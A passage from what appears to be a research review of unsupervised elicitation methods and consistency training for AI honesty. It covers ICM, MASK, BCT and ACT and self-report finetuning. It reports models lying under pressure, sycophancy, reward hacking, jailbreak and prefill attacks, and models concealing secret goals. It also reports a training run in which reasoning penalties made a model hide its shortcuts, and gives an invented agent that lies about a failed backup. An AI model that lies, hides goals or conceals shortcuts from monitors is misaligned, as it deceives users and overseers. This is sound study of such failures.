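|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.86, 0.86 | −0.31 |
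| false | false | 0.67, 0.67 | −0.81 |
| true | false | 0.33, 0.14 | −3.04 |
| false | true | 0.14, 0.33 | −3.04 |

The mixed labelings do worst because no single idea of harmlessness would produce them. The mirror image does fairly well, since a model shown that lying is labeled harmless can predict that hacking tests is harmless too. It scores below the correct labeling only because the model already associates "harmless" with honesty. If the model gave 0.4 to both uniform labelings, they would tie. So mutual predictability favors labels that follow a single concept, and it favors the correct labels over their mirror image only if the model has already learned what the words in the question mean.

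The logical rules are still useful because a set in which every statement has the same label is also very predictable.

Trying every labeling of a large set is impossible, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and improves them gradually. At each step, it picks a statement, gives it the label that the model finds more likely given the other labels, and repairs any inconsistent pair by choosing the permitted labels that score highest. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and gradually drops. For example, ICM keeps a change that lowers U by 5 with a probability of 61% at the start and about 2% after a thousand steps. Accepting some of these changes lets the search escape early mistakes. Labeling takes two to four steps per statement. Wen and colleagues then finetune the pretrained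 model on the labels.

### What ICM recovered

They tested ICM on four tasks with Llama 3.1 models. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a school math problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether an answer to a question that invites a common misconception is true. In Alpaca, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and in the last task it guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives accuracy in percent. The reference labels are the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they come from one human annotator per item.

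| Task | CCS | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Author gender | – | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The blog task tests whether ICM can bring out an ability that people lack. Five human annotators gave perfectly consistent labels but were right only 60% of the time, so consistency alone did little for accuracy here. ICM did better because the model had already learned how men's and women's blogs tend to differ.

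Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. Another Anthropic reward model graded the responses, so the scores reflect the behavior that model favors more than whether the answers are true.

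ICM failed on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible. They labeled whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem doesn't depend on whether it mentions the sun. They conclude that ICM can recover only concepts that are "salient" to the model.

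Wen and colleagues attribute ICM's results mainly to mutual predictability and less to its logical rules. Removing the rules made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every item the same label.

### Simpler methods and a leak

The tasks may also have been easy. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues finetuned a model on its own first guesses after making them consistent. This nearly matched finetuning on correct labels for GSM8K and on the reference labels for Alpaca. On Alpaca, a prompt with a single randomly labeled example scored within a percentage point of one with many correctly labeled examples. A high score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that ICM's search is responsible for it.

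They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before ICM had labeled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy rose to about 65%, then fell to 60%. Someone with no labels could not measure accuracy, so they would not know when to stop.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that the consistency rule used on TruthfulQA leaked information from the answer key. The rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their correct labels matched, and different labels if they didn't. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and several of the listed answers are wrong. The rule required these wrong answers to be labeled all true or all false, so recognizing one as false was enough to label the others. Some of ICM's 90.9%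 may come from this leak.

### When something else is more salient than truth

The sun poems show what happens when the model lacks the desired concept. A more dangerous case is when the model has the concept but another is more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets to test this case in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026). They replaced ICM with bootstrapping, which needs much less compute and uses the labels a model gives in one round as examples in its prompt for the next. They also tested CCS, PCA and probes trained with labels on the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

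One dataset tests for sycophancy. The model sees a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem, along with a remark that a professor gave one of the two answers, chosen at random. The remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most scores by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The harm thus seems to depend on how prominent the distraction is to the model.

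Another dataset, LIAR, contains political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political stance. The prompt asked whether a claim was factually correct, but all but one method produced labels that matched political stance better than correctness. For a dataset of online comments, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

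Canavan and colleagues also mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the math and unsure about the politics, but the methods' confidence was about the same for both. In their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they report that bootstrapping marked all the liberal answers correct. Such labels follow a single concept and are easy to predict from one another, so they would probably score well on mutual predictability.

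They tried two fixes for these problems, but neither worked reliably. One was ensembling, which combines up to 256 probes in case the truth is among the less prominent directions in the network. The other was adding labeled examples from the easy task. On LIAR, only ensembles of PCA probes avoided labeling by political stance, and these still labeled the comments by toxicity. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a fix for CCS that sorts the network's activity into clusters and normalizes each one separately, but it brought no appreciable improvement on the sycophancy dataset.

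Labeled examples from the easy task helped more when the training data were unbalanced. Canavan and colleagues tested how well each method could tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on data in which at least 99% of the sequences were safe. They measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. No unsupervised method exceeded 0.75. The probe trained on the easy task, comparing numbers, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

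These experiments used hidden labels to detect the failures. A company that used the same methods to check for something people can't judge would get confident, consistent labels and might not notice that the labels tracked political stance.

### The pretrained prior as a defense

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work when they do. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under a pretrained model, called the prior. This measures how well the answers predict one another but includes no separate test of logical consistency. Unlike in ICM's score, each answer is conditioned only on the answers before it, not on all the others.

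In one example, someone chooses sauces for a burger and for fries. Mayonnaise on both has probability 0.3. Four other combinations, such as mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries, have probability 0.175 each. Taken separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on the burger (0.35 versus 0.3), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on the fries (also 0.35 versus 0.3). But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, so it is the most coherent choice.

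A likelier set of answers takes fewer bits to describe, and the theory's guarantee depends on how many bits, B, the correct answers take. If a search balances coherence against accuracy on N labeled examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is about 80% if the correct answers take 100 bits to encode, but only 37% if they take 1,000. The guarantee is therefore strong only if the model already predicts the correct answers well. It also assumes labeled examples. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining already provides the equivalent of such examples, so maximizing coherence alone should work too, but they present this step as a conjecture.

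One objection is that the most coherent set of answers might be false, like a conspiracy theory. Proponents reply that the pretrained prior makes this unlikely, because most coherent falsehoods contradict something in the training text and therefore score poorly. They expect better reasoning to expose more of the remaining falsehoods, but leave open whether the prior is enough to single out the truth.

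The results on LIAR are evidence against this reply. Labeling every claim by its political stance takes few bits, since one rule covers all of them. The correct labels depend on a separate fact about each claim, and an eight-billion-parameter model may not have learned many of those facts. A false labeling can therefore be more coherent than the true one even if the prior contains no conspiracy theories. This doesn't refute the theorem, whose guarantee is weak when the truth takes many bits. Nobody ran ICM or Qiu and colleagues' own algorithm on these datasets, but Qiu and colleagues treat a simple form of bootstrapping as an approximation to coherence optimization, and bootstrapping failed on LIAR. A larger model that had learned more of the facts might do better. The quality of the prior also depends on training, and SDF can make the prior favor a falsehood.

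Qiu and colleagues' experiments give some support to their view. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of related math problems, and also incorrect but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probability when it judged each one alone. But the honest solutions raised one another's probability more than the deceptive ones did, so comparing solutions helped identify the honest ones when judging them separately had not. They conclude that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful, but SDF shows that this goes too far. They acknowledge that GPT-5 wrote its deceptions on request, and that other kinds of deception might not show the same pattern.

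In a second experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems, using its other answers as examples. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, and that round came about halfway through, although picking the best of 40 noisy rounds exaggerates the peak. Qiu and colleagues also saw the model's text become unnatural after many rounds. They recommend stopping early, but choosing when to stop requires some way to measure accuracy.

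### Self-training without a true answer

In an earlier experiment, Betz and Richardson (2022, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*) tested self-training on small models whose prior contained almost no facts. They trained the models on texts in an artificial language that can only rank 200 items, for example tennis players by height. Groups of 5, 15 or 25 simulated authors wrote the texts. Each author's ranking was consistent, but the authors disagreed with one another.

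The majority views of a group of authors can contradict each other even when each author is consistent. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. Suppose three authors rank three players from tallest to shortest. The first author's ranking is 1, 2, 3, the second's is 2, 3, 1, and the third's is 3, 1, 2. Two of the authors believe that player 1 is taller than player 2, two that player 2 is taller than player 3, and two that player 3 is taller than player 1. Betz and Richardson found that a model's credence in a sentence was close to the share of authors who believed it, as long as most of them had a view. Here the model would have a credence of about 2/3 in each claim. Those credences obey the axioms of probability, since they are an average of three possible rankings. The contradiction appears only when the model answers yes to every claim in which its credence is above 1/2.

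To repair the contradictions, Betz and Richardson adapted reflective equilibrium, a method from philosophy in which a person adjusts particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. In each of 600 steps, the model starts from sentences it strongly believes and writes texts that draw out their consequences. A program keeps the texts the model rates most probable, hides the word that states the relation in each sentence, and trains the model to fill it in. The model starts out inconsistent and revises its beliefs without new information, unlike an AGM agent.

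Self-training made the models' beliefs substantially, but not fully, consistent, and the beliefs eventually stabilized. Models that were more consistent at the start changed less. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* describes a companion study in which a newly acquired belief spread to related beliefs only after this kind of self-training. Model editing usually fails to produce this ripple effect.

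But the authors' rankings were random, except for a portion shared by all the authors in some groups. The rest had no true order for the models to recover, so the experiment could show that self-training makes beliefs more consistent, but not that it makes them more accurate.

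## Whether consistency training makes models honest

Even if self-training makes a model's beliefs consistent, the model may assert things it does not believe. For example, a model that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia may still answer Sydney when a user insists that Sydney is correct. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with or without such pressure. This makes the model honest only if it believes the answer it gives without pressure.

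### How MASK detects a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a proposition that researchers can check, such as the claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false about the proposition. For example, it might ask for a speech by a politician who boasts that poverty has almost vanished.

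Separately, Ren and colleagues ask the model neutrally about the same proposition three times. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions. Another language model reads the replies and records which version of the proposition each one supports. The reply made under pressure gives the model's statement S, and the other replies give its belief B. The model has lied if S ≠ B, and it is inaccurate if B ≠ T, where T is the truth.

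If the speech puts the poverty rate below 5% and the model's neutral answers put it above, the model has lied. If the neutral answers also put it below 5%, the speech is honest but inaccurate. MASK records no lie if the model evades the issue under pressure, or if its neutral answers conflict and so show no clear belief that the speech could contradict.

The comparison works only if the pressure prompt does not change the model's belief. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that cite new evidence, because such evidence could reasonably change the model's belief. They also excluded obvious fiction and direct orders to lie.

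Hand labels for 150 examples agreed with MASK's automated labels 86.4% of the time. MASK also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked it about its earlier statements. Its admissions and denials matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest.

### Honesty, accuracy and scale

The table shows results for five of the models that Ren and colleagues tested, the newest of which date from early 2025. The figures are percentages.

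| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was openly honest more often than any other model, but less than half the time. GPT-4o was nearly as accurate but lied far more often. Running each prompt only once also understates how readily models lie. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an example as a lie if any attempt contained one, GPT-4o's lying rate rose to 63.0%.

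Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score, which is one minus the share of lies, fell (−0.60). The smallest Llama model in the table told few lies mainly because it seldom held a belief it could contradict or made a clear statement. Counting only the cases where it did both, it lied 49% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 67% for GPT-4o. When Ren and colleagues left out examples where a model had no belief, the negative correlation between computation and honesty weakened, and under the ten-attempt rule it disappeared. More training computation did not make these models honest, but the results are weak evidence that it made them less honest.

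Larger models also gave more consistent answers to the neutral questions, so by MASK's definition they had more beliefs and therefore more opportunities to lie. Their beliefs were more accurate, but what they said under pressure still did not match them.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues train models on pairs of prompts. A plain prompt might ask for the sum of 2 and 2 and offer 4 and 5 as options. The wrapped prompt adds a misleading cue, such as the user's remark that 5 looks right. The model learns to treat the wrapped prompt as it treats the plain one. Its own behavior on the plain prompt is the target, so the training requires no correct answers. It also requires no logical rules, unlike the training of LoCo-LMs.

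The output-based version is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024. BCT records the model's reply y to the plain prompt, then trains the model to give that reply to the wrapped prompt by minimizing

−log P(y | wrapped prompt)

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the network's internal activity instead. It minimizes the average, over layers l and token positions t, of

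‖h(wrapped, l, t) − h₀(plain, l, t)‖²

where h is the activity of the model in training and h₀ is the activity of the original model. ACT compares only the tokens at the end that the two prompts share, because training on every position proved unstable. It uses no replies at all.

Before any training, Irpan and colleagues gave a small Gemma 2 model prompts wrapped with a cue suggesting a wrong answer, and replaced its activations with those from the plain prompts. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations at every layer and position largely replaces the wrapped prompt with the plain one, so the test can't show whether the model believed the right answer while it was reading the cue.

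The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer that a user suggested, in percent.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

BCT and ACT did about equally well, except that ACT barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models became better at keeping their answers, but their accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion rose or fell by at most 2.5 points.

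The methods differed more on jailbreaks, which use role-play or other tricks to make a model carry out harmful requests. BCT cut the average success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash across two test sets from 57.5% to 5.7%, while ACT cut it only to 38.1%. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. The share of these requests it answered fell from 93.8% to 75.5% after BCT and to 88.3% after ACT.

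A model that gives in to a user may have taken the user's opinion as evidence and revised its belief, in which case it isn't lying. MASK's prompts are designed to rule this out, but the sycophancy questions are not. If a cue is evidence, consistency training teaches the model to disregard it. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore too much.

### Which part of the network to train

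*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, June 2026) added two more internal versions. AttCT makes the attention heads focus on the same tokens in both prompts, and MLPCT matches the activity inside the feed-forward layers. On a sycophancy measure where the untrained model scores 1 and lower is better, AttCT averaged 0.019 and MLPCT 0.19 over five models. Both did much better than BCT, though ACT remained the best method on another sycophancy test.

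BCT did better than the internal methods when the problem developed over the course of a reply or conversation. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an enthusiastic agreement to help, and lets the model continue. BCT eliminated the effect of these attacks on harmful requests. The two prompts were the same up to the start of the reply, which gave the internal methods almost no training signal. In another test, a user rejected every answer for 20 turns, until the untrained model wrote as if in distress. BCT nearly eliminated this behavior, but all three internal methods made it worse.

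Gautam and colleagues also found that ACT, AttCT and MLPCT changed the network's activity in similar directions, while BCT changed it in a different one. This fits Irpan and colleagues' finding that BCT reduced sycophancy even as the internal activity for the two prompts moved further apart. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer to both prompts without processing them the same way.

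Training against one kind of pressure sometimes helped with another. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT on jailbreaks reduced the sycophancy score from 1.00 to 0.42, but barely changed the jailbreak success rate, which went from 0.49 to 0.51. BCT on the repeated rejections raised the jailbreak success rate to 0.87. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a request for help with a weapon.

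### When the plain answer is the problem

All these methods train the model to behave as it does without pressure, so its behavior without pressure has to be good. For their jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only the prompts where the original model had refused the plain request. They warn that consistency training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this risk on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. In 80% of runs, the most effective methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. But sycophancy usually rose, falling in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. These percentages don't measure how large the changes were.

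The sycophantic models were trained on conversations in which a user proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The models then also confirmed wrong answers, such as 8 for 48 and 18, when the correct answer is 6. Irpan and colleagues probably got better results because ordinary models usually answer a plain question without flattery, which makes them better examples to copy than models that habitually agree.

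Africa and Mani also studied methods that sample several replies and train on the one with the highest score, such as the model's own confidence. They proved that this selection increases a bad behavior if higher-scoring replies are more likely to show it, and reduces the behavior if they are less likely to. Suppose a model flatters the user in 60% of its replies, and its flattering replies always score higher than its frank ones. The highest-scoring of three replies is then frank only if all three are frank, so flattery rises to 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% of the selected replies. If the frank replies always score higher, flattery falls to 0.6³ ≈ 22%.

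In the experiments, however, selection was not the main cause of the changes. Training on the model's own replies without any selection explained much of the fall in unstable misbehavior such as reward hacking. Selection and self-revision contributed more to the rise in sycophancy.

### Consistency training for honesty under pressure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a more direct test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, and compared the results with ideas from 28 human researchers. For deception, they trained Gemma 2 2B and scored it on three of MASK's six types of pressure prompt. The agents' best method and the best human idea were both forms of consistency training that used the model's own answers to neutral questions as the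 target for its answers under pressure.

Training the model only to ignore pressure might teach it to contradict everyone, so the agents' method used matched pairs of examples. One passage might state that Sydney is the capital of Australia and include an instruction to continue truthfully. The training reply opens with a brief correction and then gives the model's own answer, Canberra. The other passage is identical except that it names Canberra, and the reply continues without a correction. The model can tell the two apart only by whether the stated claim is true. Other examples trained the model to keep following harmless formatting instructions.

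For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents' best method closed 82% of the gap, measured as a geometric mean over the tests. If the untrained model had scored 0.50 on every test, this would mean a score of 0.91. The best human idea closed less of the gap, but the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents also scored about 150 methods for each kind of misbehavior, and picking the highest of so many noisy scores overstates how well the best method works.

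The gains held, at least in part, on prompts unlike those used in training. The agents' leading method beat the untrained model on DeceptionBench, a benchmark the agents never saw. The method chosen for further tests also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. In a third test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new scenarios designed to elicit deception and rated the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 to 10. The average rating fell from 7.5 to 5.7, which still left a good deal of deception.

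Methods with higher MASK scores did not reliably do better in these conversations. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, about the same as the top-ranked method. One from the bottom scored 8.1, worse than no training, even though it had slightly improved the model's MASK score. The top-ranked method also seems to have made the model worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues report drops in instruction following of 9.5 to 12 points for deception and four other kinds of misbehavior, although their test was too small to establish a loss of that size.

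MASK also favors this kind of training because it scores whether the pressured statement agrees with the neutral answer, and the training teaches the model to make the two agree. The score would rise even if the neutral answer were insincere. A model could also avoid being marked as a liar by giving vague answers when asked neutrally, since there would then be no recorded belief for it to contradict. The human proposal included a check for this.

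### A consistent lie and an honest mistake

Consistency training pushes a model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when asked plainly. Honesty requires that the answer under pressure match what the model believes. The training therefore makes the model honest only if its plain answer is sincere, and nothing in the training ensures that. Two invented cases show why this matters.

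Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's files, and last night's backup failed. A manager asks whether the backup worked, and the agent says yes. It says yes again when the manager adds that a failure would be embarrassing, and when a colleague asks whether the files could be restored from the backup.

In the first case, the agent has read the error message. It keeps last week's copy, which it would normally delete, and schedules another attempt. Its three answers agree, but it acts as though they are false, so it is lying. BCT would correct nothing, because the plain and pressured answers already match. MASK would treat the neutral "yes" as the agent's belief and score the agent as honest but inaccurate. If the agent had admitted the failure under pressure, MASK would have scored the admission as a lie, and BCT would have trained the agent not to make it.

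In the second case, a faulty log lists the backup as successful. The agent believes the log, deletes last week's copy and gives the same three answers. The answers are still false, but this agent is honest, like a model that sincerely reports an implanted belief. An observer can tell the two agents apart only by what each did with the old copy.

Broad tests, especially those that include actions, make lying harder because a lie has to stay consistent across more questions. If the first agent were asked whether it is safe to delete last week's copy, for example, it would have to contradict itself or risk losing the files. But models told to deceive often keep their stories consistent, although Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, found that some were much less consistent than others.

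Comparing what a model asserts with what it believes therefore tests honesty only if the researcher has measured the belief correctly. Asking neutral questions is a reasonable way to measure it when the model has no reason to lie in reply, as is probably true for most of MASK's propositions, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model is hiding something it has done.

### Admissions that match the model's belief

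In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained a model to admit false answers rather than repeat them, a method they call self-report finetuning. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the model answers a school-level question, correctly in half the conversations and wrongly in the rest. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

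One study tested GPT-4.1 and a finetuned version of it on four long tasks where the instructions included a secret goal, such as getting a user to reveal an email address, and an order to keep that goal confidential. When questioned afterward, the original model always denied having a secret goal, while the finetuned model nearly always admitted it. Finetuning raised the F1 score for detecting secret goals from 0 to 0.98. The finetuned model also revealed 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. The finetuned model still pursued the secret goals as successfully as the original did.

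A model's beliefs about easy questions are usually true, so the result doesn't show whether the admissions had to match the model's beliefs or the truth. To separate the two, Li and colleagues used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They treated that answer as the model's belief.

Suppose the model is confident that the answer to a question is 12, but the correct answer is 15. In one version of the training data, the model answers 12 and then says its answer was false. This is factually correct, but it teaches the model to deny what it believes. In the other version, the model answers 12 and then says its answer was true, which is wrong but sincere. Training on the first version mostly eliminated the model's honesty about secret goals, while training on the second restored much of it, though not all.

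This is the best evidence here that a model can learn honesty separately from accuracy. It also suggests that training models on correct answers to questions beyond their knowledge may teach them to assert things they do not believe. The agents' method in Chen and colleagues' experiment largely avoided that danger because its corrections concerned capitals, currencies and other facts that even a small model usually knows.

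When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, and supplied the wrong answers as text instead of training it to produce them, it revealed no details of its secret goals. This result is harder to explain in terms of belief. The full training also made the model less obedient in general. It followed the system prompt over a conflicting user request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of the admissions may therefore have occurred because the model was less inclined to obey the instruction to keep its goals secret. The model was also given its goals in the prompt, so the results may not carry over to a goal that a model acquires in training and cannot put into words.

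### Penalizing what a model writes

A model's written reasoning can provide further evidence of what it believes, because it may include things that the answer leaves out. Training can make that evidence less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Like consistency training, this rewarded the model for what its text looked like.

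Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had made the reasoning a less reliable guide to the model's behavior, and anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was behaving much better. Google gives this case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.
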